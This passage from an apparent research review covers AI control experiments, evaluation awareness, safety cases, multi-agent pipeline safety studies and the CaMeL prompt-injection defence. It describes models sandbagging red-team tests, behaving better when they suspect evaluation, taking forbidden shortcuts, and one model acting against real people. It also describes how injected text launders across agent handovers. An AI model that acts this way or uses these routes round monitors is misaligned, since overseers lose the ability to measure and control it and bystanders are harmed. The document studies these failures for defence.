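The usual baselines don't include a unified agent with the same tools, permissions, monitor and amount of engineer time. A good result is therefore evidence for using checkpoints, but it doesn't show whether separating proposers, critics and executors improves safety.

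The attacker in these tests is also hostile because researchers tell it to be. A model that sabotages payment code at a researcher's request is, in a sense, being helpful. It may refuse, make less than its full effort, or attack in the obvious way the instructions suggest. A model with aims of its own might be more patient. But the instructed model has advantages that a real saboteur might lack, such as a description of the safeguards and a team of people improving its strategy. The tests could therefore understate or overstate the danger, and a red team can reduce this bias only by making the attacks as strong as it can.

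Researchers need thousands of runs, so they prefer tasks that a program can grade, such as small repairs with a good set of tests. The new payment system from Soares's objection is a poor fit, because nobody can grade a whole design automatically and a weakness in it might not show for years. If reviewers catch 80% of the harm in small repairs, they could still miss far more than 20% in a design that large.

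Staged systems are also hard to test because they combine several interacting agents. Casper and Mindermann note that red-teaming is particularly difficult in such settings, because failures that come from the interaction often appear unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Testing a hostile proposer against one monitor is feasible because the arrangement is much simpler than Drexler's competing planners, critics and specialised agents. But such a test leaves out much of what an advocate of open agency wants to know about.

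Future attackers will be stronger as well. Clymer and colleagues say that a red team must be "sufficiently competitive" with the models and users it stands in for, and they admit that this could be difficult to justify, since no red team is likely to think of every strategy. A team that matches this year's models may fall behind next year's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. A monitor's test results should therefore be treated as temporary. If the company replaces its untrusted model with a stronger one and keeps the old monitor, it needs to run the hostile tests again.

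### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its operators intend. A Chinese news report on the paper, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

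cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A perfectly invariant model could suspect a test 96% of the time and the results would still be valid. Anthropic's measure comes closer to what matters because it uses evidence from inside the model to judge whether suspicion of a test shaped a substantive choice. By this measure, suspicion did so in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that the measure doesn't show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

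*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect by adding a line that told the model its environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. The line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 53% of runs with it and 57% without. The work took a couple of days and used a single test environment, and the author calls it very tentative.

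In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing made a large one. True and false descriptions of the test moved the scores in opposite directions. This may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line stated both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so test scores do not always overstate a model's safety.

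At first sight, this matters less for control experiments than for tests of good behaviour, because the company has already asked the untrusted model to act as an attacker and doesn't need to trick it into revealing its character. But the company does need the model to try hard. A model that wanted weak safeguards to pass could attack badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the company would overestimate how well the monitor works. The red team can add its own ideas or train the model to attack well, but it may struggle to tell whether the model is trying its hardest.

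A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, since a model can't fake getting past a monitor. In tests of ordinary behaviour, a model's suspicion that it is being tested casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones, which still deserve to be taken seriously. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to act against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

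### Zero failures in *n* trials

Even an attacker that tries its hardest can't show that a miss rate is zero. Let *p* be the chance that a harmful attempt gets past the safeguards. If the red team makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that the safeguards stop them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

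For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The bound is about 1% after 300 attempts without a success, and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%. A single success raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

Even with a bound of 1%, a hostile model that attempted harm ten times a month could succeed about once every ten months, which is far too often if the harm is a leak of every customer's records.

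The formula also needs trials that are independent and similar to the attempts the company will face in use. Three hundred attempts might consist of 30 ideas, each run ten times. If an idea that fails once always fails, the red team has made only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. The red team also gets no bound for kinds of attack that nobody tried, and a weaker one for conditions it rarely tested. For example, the reviewer described earlier is overloaded in the last hour of a ten-hour day, which is when a hostile model would choose to attack. If the team spreads 300 attempts evenly over the day, only 30 fall in that hour, so even if all of them fail, the bound for that hour is about 10%.

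A good attacker learns from each failure and changes its approach, so its hundredth attempt may be much more dangerous than its first. The better a red team imitates such an attacker, the less its attempts resemble repeated draws from one distribution, and the less the 3/*n* bound means. The team should therefore search for the strongest attack it can find, then run that attack many times on fresh tasks to estimate how often it works. This gives a reasonable bound for that attack, but confidence that no stronger attack exists depends on how good the search was, which no formula can measure.

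### Safety cases

A company deciding whether to deploy the system needs to combine such numbers with everything else it knows. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics objected that fixed rules did not encourage developers to assess their own systems comprehensively. Defence, aerospace and other industries now use safety cases, often to decide whether to build, buy or license something.

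Clymer and colleagues lay out six steps for AI. For the billing company they would go roughly as follows:

1. Describe the whole system, including the people in it, and the decision to be made.
2. Name the unacceptable outcomes, such as customer records leaving the company.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that engineers really do read what the monitor flags.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as an untrusted coding model together with its monitor.
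5. Show that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

Control experiments supply evidence mainly for the fifth step. They support the argument that although the model could do harm if left alone, the safeguards prevent it, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. The alternatives are to argue that the model cannot do the harm, that it can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety.

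A control argument may need thousands of trials to support it. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a period of deployment. If the company applies that figure to a leak of all its records, and a hostile model gets one attempt, 3,000 trials without a missed attack would support the claim that the risk is acceptable. If the model gets ten independent attempts and the company only blocks the ones it catches, the miss rate per attempt has to be about ten times lower, which takes 30,000 such trials to show. If the company instead withdraws the model after catching one attempt, 3,000 are enough, because the model can succeed only if its first attempt goes unnoticed.

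The company could also argue that the model probably isn't hostile. If it put the chance of hostility at 10%, a miss rate of 1% would meet the same threshold, and 300 clean trials would be enough. But most of the evidence for the 10% figure would come from tests of good behaviour, which are the tests most undermined if the model suspects it is being tested. That would weaken the argument, perhaps too much to justify running fewer trials.

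Published safety arguments can easily leave unclear how much of a system was tested. Anthropic (2026) released a risk assessment for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Three days after the date on the document, the company amended it to clarify that its red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Testing a component and testing the full system are both worthwhile, but a safety case that relies on the full system needs evidence about how flagged work reaches a person and what that person does with it.

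Outside reviewers can catch such slips if they have enough access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a later Anthropic report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. A review of this kind can find a gap in the reasoning, but it can't discover that a monitor misses more than its developer believes.

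*Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that critics in other industries have long complained that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and hard to review. The people who write a safety case also usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues propose that evaluators also read a "risk case" that argues the opposite side, as in a trial. They also propose that auditors keep checking the safety case after deployment and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. For the billing company, whoever wrote the risk case could begin with the kinds of attack that the red team never tried.

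## Experiments that compare pipelines with single agents

Control experiments usually change the reviewer and leave the rest of the system alone. To test whether dividing up the work matters, researchers have to keep the model and task the same and change the architecture, meaning which components exist, what information each one receives, and which ones can overrule the others. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do this. Some count ordinary mistakes and others count harmful requests that the system carries out, and a design that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

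### Ordinary mistakes on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, agents work on the task separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator agent assigns work to the others and checks their reasoning before combining it. In the decentralised design, agents debate as equals. The hybrid design adds some direct discussion between agents to the centralised design.

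They ran these five architectures on six sets of tasks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Every architecture had the same tools and instructions and a matched computation budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computation. But the members of a team shared its budget, so each had less than the single agent.

The centralised design is the closest of the four to a pipeline with a checkpoint. Its average success rates look like this beside the single agent's:

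| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

The +80.8% for financial analysis was the best result of any team. The worst was −70.0%, for the independent design on Minecraft crafting, where the success rate fell from 57% to 17%. The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

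Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings. Crafting does not suit a team because each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

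The most reliable pattern was that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If the billing company's model usually repairs double payments correctly by itself, the company should not expect a team of copies to make fewer mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work mistakes caused as they passed between agents, with the single agent set at 1. This "error amplification" was 17.2 for the independent design and 4.4 for the centralised one. They attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which intercepts mistakes before they reach the final answer.

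The single agent failed on about 53% of tasks, the centralised team on 54% and the independent team on 63%, so the teams did not fail 17 or 4 times as often, as these figures might suggest. Error amplification by itself also did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other features, such as efficiency. On average, the centralised design only made up for what the independent design lost by dividing the work, and it took 28 turns per task to do this, compared with 7 for the single agent. Its improvement over the independent design may not come entirely from checking, because the orchestrator also assigns the tasks.

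The orchestrator did most to reduce omissions, in which an agent failed to use something established earlier. These affected 16% to 25% of the single agent's work and 8% of the centralised team's. The orchestrator did less to reduce arithmetic that drifted away from the right answer. Teams also had failures that a single agent can't have, in which agents misread each other's messages or conflicted over which agent was doing which task. These were rare in the centralised design, at 1.8%, but reached 12.4% in the more complicated hybrid.

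All of these are honest errors, since no agent in the experiment was trying to hide anything. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report supported by the Australian government, describes two ways such errors grow: one agent's mistake can spread through the others, and agents can agree with a mistake instead of checking it. An orchestrator can often catch an honest mistake because the agent that made it leaves evidence, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. A hostile agent would remove that evidence by making the parts add up, so the factor of 4.4 can't be used to estimate how often a reviewer would miss errors from a hostile component.

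### Harmful requests and the planner

A model may answer a harmful request differently when the request reaches it through a pipeline rather than directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* that comparing the two answers mixes the effects of three changes. The request may arrive in different words. A planner may refuse it or rewrite it as steps before it reaches the executor, the model that carries out the steps. The executor's instructions may also include a claim that the planner has already approved the work.

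To separate these changes, they sent 30 harmful requests, for things such as data theft, fraud and sabotage, along five routes. Each request had an open version and a version disguised as routine work. Four models took turns as executor and answered every request three times on each route, and another model judged whether each answer complied. These are the shares that did:

| Request | Planner | Claim of approval | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
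|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | No | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Disguised | No | No | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Disguised | Yes | No | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Open | Yes | Yes | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Disguised | Yes | Yes | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

Claude planned for the other three models, and GPT planned for Claude.

With open requests, the full pipeline made GPT and Claude safer than they were alone and made Gemini and DeepSeek more dangerous. Someone who tested the four models directly would choose Gemini as the safest executor, but in the pipeline it came third. The Claude planner refused 46.7% of the open requests, which by itself could only have lowered compliance, yet Gemini's compliance rose more than fourfold. Something about receiving the request as a planner's approved steps must have made Gemini more likely to comply.

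The three changes can also cancel each other out. GPT complied with 43.3% of open requests sent directly and 43.3% of disguised requests sent through the full pipeline, because the disguise raised compliance by 21 percentage points, the planner lowered it by 23, and the claim of approval raised it by 2. The claim of approval raised compliance by 11 points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek but lowered it by 17 for Claude.

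Liu and colleagues then looked at how the planner had protected GPT. In a set of runs with open requests, GPT complied in 6.3% of cases after the planner refused and in 78.6% after it produced steps. The planner therefore protected GPT mainly by refusing, and turning the request into a plan gave no visible protection.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the steps can make matters worse, since 78.6% is higher than the 64.4% for disguised requests with no planner. This is harder to accept, because the percentages match 1 case in 16 and 11 in 14, and with only 14 cases the difference between 78.6% and 64.4% could easily be chance. The planner also probably refused the most blatant requests, leaving those GPT was more likely to accept anyway.

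Refusal explains less of the result for disguised requests. The Claude planner refused only 8.9% of them, so refusals can account for at most 9 of the 23 points by which it lowered GPT's compliance. The rest must come from something else in its output, perhaps added warnings. If we treat the planner as a reviewer and count each request it didn't refuse as a miss, Claude missed 53% of open requests and 91% of disguised ones, while GPT missed 87% and 99%.

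One of the easiest changes to make had one of the largest effects. When Liu and colleagues removed the claim of approval and told the executor to judge the planner's steps independently, compliance with disguised requests fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT and from 60.0% to 23.3% for DeepSeek. The planner, the executor and the order of the stages stayed the same. The comparison used only harmful tasks, so it didn't measure how often a suspicious executor might also refuse legitimate work. Still, a company that tells each stage of its pipeline that the previous one has approved everything loses a chance to catch harmful requests.

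The choice of planner also mattered a great deal. When Gemini planned for itself, its compliance rose by 66 points between the open, direct request and the disguised request in the full pipeline, compared with 30 points when Claude was the planner. When Claude planned for itself, its compliance fell by 14 points, although that result was not statistically significant. A company would therefore have to test the pair of models it means to use.

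The evidence has several weaknesses. The executors were small models with no tools, so the experiment measured what they would write, not what they could do. None of the twelve effects (three changes for each of four models) stayed statistically significant after Liu and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. The AI judges often disagreed, and the main judge counted 13 to 28 points more compliance than the most lenient scoring of the same answers, although the ordering of the routes did not change. Rewriting may also have removed the harmful meaning from some disguised requests, in which case complying with them was harmless.

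Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 requests adapted from four published sets of tests. Disguising the requests again raised compliance for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and this effect became statistically significant when they pooled both sets of requests. The total effect of the pipeline was less stable. For DeepSeek it fell from +21 points to −6, though the fall could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that wording matters, but rather little evidence for any general claim about how dangerous pipelines are.

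### Components that see only part of the task

A pipeline may carry out a request that its models would refuse. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with several team designs on harmful tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. In a web browser, the single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks, an orchestrator with one executor completed 5%, and an orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%. The design with specialists also did slightly better on legitimate tasks, so the more dangerous design would have scored higher on an ordinary test of usefulness.

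In programming tasks, even one executor raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 9% to 14%, and a chain of agents that designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code completed 43%. That chain looks a lot like the billing pipeline. Its reviewer was assigned to review code, and Hagag and colleagues did not test any component assigned to watch for harm.

Their explanation is that a component given a small piece of the task may not recognise what the whole is for. One browser result supports this. When all members of a team saw the full goal, harmful completions were 7%, lower than for the single agent. The team also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 81% against 93%, but when its members shared a memory as well, it completed 98% of them and harmful completions were 8%.

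This is a problem for open agency because the narrow channels Drexler recommends to prevent collusion also make it harder for a component to detect that it is helping with something harmful. The billing company could address this by limiting the information the coding model receives and giving a separate reviewer the original request, the plan and the finished code.

Other comparisons had similar results. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), a single agent running on GPT-4o followed the rules in 72.1% of cases, and a team that debated its decisions did so in 70.3%. A hierarchical team followed them in only 38.5%, although it completed the most tasks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, reports that attacks succeeded more often against multi-agent systems than against the same model working alone.

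The underlying model can affect safety more than the pipeline's design does. In Hagag and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any design and none of the harmful programming tasks. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that delegating to an equally strong agent kept errors near the single-agent rate, while delegating to a weaker one raised them sharply. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' web research tasks, teams did better with a weak orchestrator and strong agents than with a strong orchestrator and weak agents. These results matter for pipelines with a trusted model, because that model is usually the weaker one. An engineer who reads only the trusted model's summary of a change has only the information in that summary to judge it by.

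### A separate safety judge

None of these designs included a component that only looked for danger. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested one in simulated kitchens. A model controls a robot that has a household job, such as washing a knife, and the researchers add a hazard, such as a phone in the sink. The robot is supposed to deal with the hazard before it continues.

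Models were much better at spotting hazards when somebody asked about them than at dealing with them during a job. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suspected that the job was crowding out attention to safety, so they divided the roles. One copy of the model acted as a safety judge and described any hazard in the scene. A second copy read the judge's description and chose the robot's next action. These are the results for one of the larger models, Qwen 3 VL 32B, which also received a written description of each scene:

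| Hazard | Judge recognised it | Dealt with, one agent | Dealt with, separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal or flammable object in the microwave | 75.7% | 0.7% | 71.1% |
| Object in the sink that water would damage | 60.4% | 1.9% | 49.1% |
| Something left open that could cause a fall | 16.0% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Food at risk of spoiling | 9.5% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Stove left on | 99.5% | 71.2% | 43.7% |
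| Item on a dirty floor | 82.4% | 24.3% | 8.1% |
| Average | 57.2% | 19.7% | 32.5% |

The separate judge helped on average, and for eight of the nine models tested this way. The same model filled both roles, so the improvement came from separating them, not from a more capable reviewer. As the judge, the model used knowledge that it already had but rarely applied while doing the task itself.

But the robot failed to act on more than two fifths of the judge's correct warnings, even if every hazard it dealt with was one the judge had named. For the stove, the judge was almost always right, yet the robot did worse with the judge's advice than without it.

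The judge could warn the robot but not stop it. Letting it stop the robot at every reported hazard, like a monitor that blocks flagged work, would cause many needless stops, because the judge also reported hazards in 57% of scenes that had none. Most of the other models raised false alarms at least as often. These false alarms may partly explain why the warnings had so little effect on the robot, much as Axelsson expected people to disregard warnings after reading too many false ones, but the experiment did not test this.

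The test was also easier than working in a real kitchen. At each step, the researchers gave the model a correct history of everything done so far, so its earlier mistakes could not accumulate. They expect the gap between recognising hazards and dealing with them to be wider in practice. The hazards, such as a phone in the sink, were also accidental, and nobody had placed them where the judge was likely to miss them.

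### Planning first or step by step

A single model can also work in stages, first writing a plan and then carrying it out. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that work this way with agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last. Both kinds used real tools for managing email, files, databases and cloud services. While working on harmless requests, the agents came across malicious instructions that the researchers had planted in outside material.

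Across four models, the attacks succeeded in 79.05% of cases against plan-first agents and 90.55% against step-by-step agents:

| Model | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

A plan made in advance gives the agent something to check unexpected instructions against, and it partly separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. With a plan, the share of attacks that failed rose from 9% to 21%. But plan-first agents still carried out nearly four in five attacks, and DeepSeek did slightly worse with a plan.

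Nobody reviewed the plans or held the agents to them, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out existing defences. A runtime that refused any action missing from an approved plan could presumably stop many more attacks, but it would also prevent agents from changing their plans when that would be useful. If the billing company's agent planned to edit one file and then found from the logs that the fault was in another, it would have to make a new plan after reading the outside material. Zhang and colleagues mention this loss of flexibility as a trade-off.

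### Architecture as a cause of safety

These results don't support a general claim that pipelines are safer or less safe than single agents. The same architecture helped with one model and hurt with another, and changing the executor's instruction affected compliance more than most design changes did.

A pipeline seems to be safer when one component sees the whole request, is specifically assigned to check safety, and can refuse. It seems to be less safe when each component sees only a fragment and relies on another to check the rest.

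To measure what the division of work adds, the billing company would need four arrangements with the same model, tools and budget. Suppose it found that these shares of attempted harm failed (the numbers are invented):

| | No reviewer | Reviewer that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Unified agent | 30% | 80% |
| Staged system | 20% | 85% |

Adding a reviewer to the unified agent improves the result by 50 points, and using a staged system with a reviewer instead improves it by 55. A study that compared only the unified agent without a reviewer and the staged system with one could therefore make staging look responsible for the whole 55-point improvement. Staging loses 10 points without a reviewer and gains 5 with one, perhaps because the stages give the reviewer clearer records to read.

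None of the studies above covers all four cells. Kim and colleagues matched the budgets but measured honest errors. Hagag and colleagues divided the work in many ways without a safety reviewer, and Torres-Fonseca and colleagues added a reviewer that could not block anything.

The attackers in these studies were also outside the system, either users with harmful requests or people who had planted instructions in outside material. The models themselves were not trying to cause harm. This matters most for Liu and colleagues' result, because a hostile planner would have no reason to refuse its own plan. Without the planner's refusals, any remaining safety would have to come from the later stages, including an executor whose compliance varied by 47 points depending on how its instructions described the planner.

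## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

The plan-first agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could depart from their plans. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, makes an agent follow its plan and hides outside material from the model that writes the plan. The resulting guarantee does not, in general, hold when several protected agents are joined, which researchers can work out because the guarantee is precise.

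CaMeL is a defence against prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, and the system follows them as if they came from its user.

### Planning without reading

Suppose the billing company uses an AI agent to handle complaints about double payments. The agent has to read emails from strangers, and it can look up customer records and issue refunds. CaMeL divides such work between two models and an ordinary program, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

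The planning model receives the employee's request but never the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the complaint, get the invoice number from it, look up the payments, and refund one if there are two. The reading model extracts the invoice number from the email, but it has no tools, so it can't act. The ordinary program, called the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It stores the invoice number in a variable and never passes the contents to the planning model.

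If the email also contains an instruction to send a copy of the customer database, the reading model may well try to follow it. But the model can only return a value for the plan to use, and no step in the plan sends the database anywhere.

An attacker could still get the reading model to return the wrong invoice number, and a correct step would then act on bad data. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and the interpreter checks these tags against written policies before each tool call. For example, a policy could block any refund to an account number that came from an email.

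### Control-flow integrity

An agent has control-flow integrity if untrusted material can't add steps to the agent's plan. Such material may still affect which planned steps the agent takes. For example, a complaint can lead to a refund or no refund, because the planning model provided for both.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the property formally. Let *u* be the trusted information, such as the user's instruction and the descriptions of the tools, and let *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ be the results that tools have returned so far. A control-flow plan is a program *P* that determines the next tool call from those results:

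next call = *P*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ).

The agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows such a program and trusted information alone determines *P*.

Read literally, this definition is too broad. An agent that obeyed every email would meet it if its model always gave the same answer to the same text, because its next call would still be a function of its results. The definition does restrict CaMeL, because the planning model writes *P* out in full, including every call *P* could make, before any untrusted result arrives.

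Even then, an attacker can feed the plan false information to make it take a branch the attacker prefers. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this "branch steering". Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent it, so the tags and policies matter.

### Why the guarantee fails for joined agents

Now suppose the company splits the work among three agents. One reads complaints, one issues refunds, and the third, an orchestrator, takes requests from employees and calls the other two. Each agent runs CaMeL, with its own planning model, reading model and interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues study systems like this, in which the agents form a tree. A parent agent calls a child the way it calls any tool, and the child treats the parent's message as an instruction from its user.

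The complaints agent returns a summary of an email, and the orchestrator correctly treats the summary as untrusted data and keeps it from its planning model. But the orchestrator's plan inserts the summary into a message to the refunds agent. The refunds agent treats the whole message as trusted, because the orchestrator is its user, and passes it to its planning model. Words from a stranger's email can then influence the refunds agent's plan, even though each agent followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

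They prove that the problem is general, using two assumptions about what users can ask for:

1. For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
2. For any agent and any two of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call one and then call the other with an argument that depends on the result. The two tools may be the same, and a child agent counts as a tool.

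The claim is that a system of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if every agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

To prove it, take an agent *A* with such a tool. Because the tree has at least two agents, *A* has a child or a parent. If *A* has a child, then by assumption 2 some instruction makes *A* call the tool and send the child a message that depends on the result. The child's planning model reads the message, so untrusted data helps determine the child's plan.

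If *A* has a parent instead, then by assumption 1 the parent can tell *A* to call the tool and report the result. By assumption 2, some instruction makes the parent do this and then send *A* a second message that depends on the report. *A* kept the tool's result away from its planning model, but that model reads the second message and treats it as an instruction. In both cases, untrusted data has helped to determine a plan, so the system lacks control-flow integrity.

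Peters-Gill and colleagues call their assumptions mild, and they are for agents that talk in ordinary sentences, because an orchestrator mostly passes on results. But the proof shows only that some instruction exposes the system, not how often real instructions do. A company whose agents never forward outside text might never give such an instruction.

The failure also occurred in a demonstration with three protected agents running GPT-5.2, where planted text changed one agent's plan but not the other two. Protecting each agent still blocks attacks that depend on hijacking one particular agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried a published attack of this kind five times and it failed every time, although that result is consistent with a success rate as high as 45%.

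Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form unsafe systems, and CaMeL is an exact example. This is a reason to be wary of certifying a pipeline one component at a time, since a pipeline has a handover after every stage, but it isn't a reason to go back to a unified agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends hardening the system as a whole, on the grounds that its components will remain unreliable.

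### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and data. The child agent's planning model reads the instruction, such as "refund the duplicate payment on the invoice provided". The data, in this case the invoice number, is passed as a variable that the child's plan can use but its planning model can't read.

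The interpreter enforces the division with two rules. An instruction to another agent must not depend on any tool's output, and variables keep their tags when they move between agents. The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity, because it makes assumption 2 false for instructions. The user's request determines the top agent's plan, which determines the instructions to its children, which determine their plans, and so on down the tree. Replacing each call to a child with the child's own plan gives a single plan for the whole system, and nothing untrusted has influenced it. The second rule lets the company apply one set of data policies across all the agents.

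This argument depends on an interpreter that tracks every influence of data on an instruction, and CaMeL's interpreter doesn't. Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that it misses some indirect influences, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL has the same gap. The software that implements the protocol may therefore sometimes break the protocol's rule, even though the protocol has a proof.

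Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language for agents and used computer-checked proofs to show that every program in it has a stronger property. Roughly, changing the untrusted input can't change the probabilities of protected outcomes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A programmer can mark untrusted data as trusted, but only with an explicit command that an auditor can find. Because the theorem covers every program, it should also cover several agents written as one program. On a set of banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

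### Attack rates and lost work

To test the repair, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in what they read. An orchestrator delegated each task to between two and four specialised agents. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, with 949 cases for each model and configuration:

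| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent protected | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all the successful attacks. Attacks still succeeded in about nine of 4,745 runs (0.2%). Each passed through a handover in the way the proof describes, and the repair stopped all of them.

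Safe parts therefore did sometimes make an unsafe whole here, but rarely, at least against attacks from a benchmark built for single agents. Attackers who designed their text to cross a handover would probably succeed more often. The zeros are also weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 949 independent attempts would put the true rate below about 0.3%, but these cases aren't independent, because they pair 97 tasks with only 35 attackers' goals.

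No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and because, in a large public competition, attackers who adapted succeeded against every frontier model tested.

They measured the cost on a separate workplace benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment. After they excluded 29 impossible tasks, 112 remained:

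| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent protected | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

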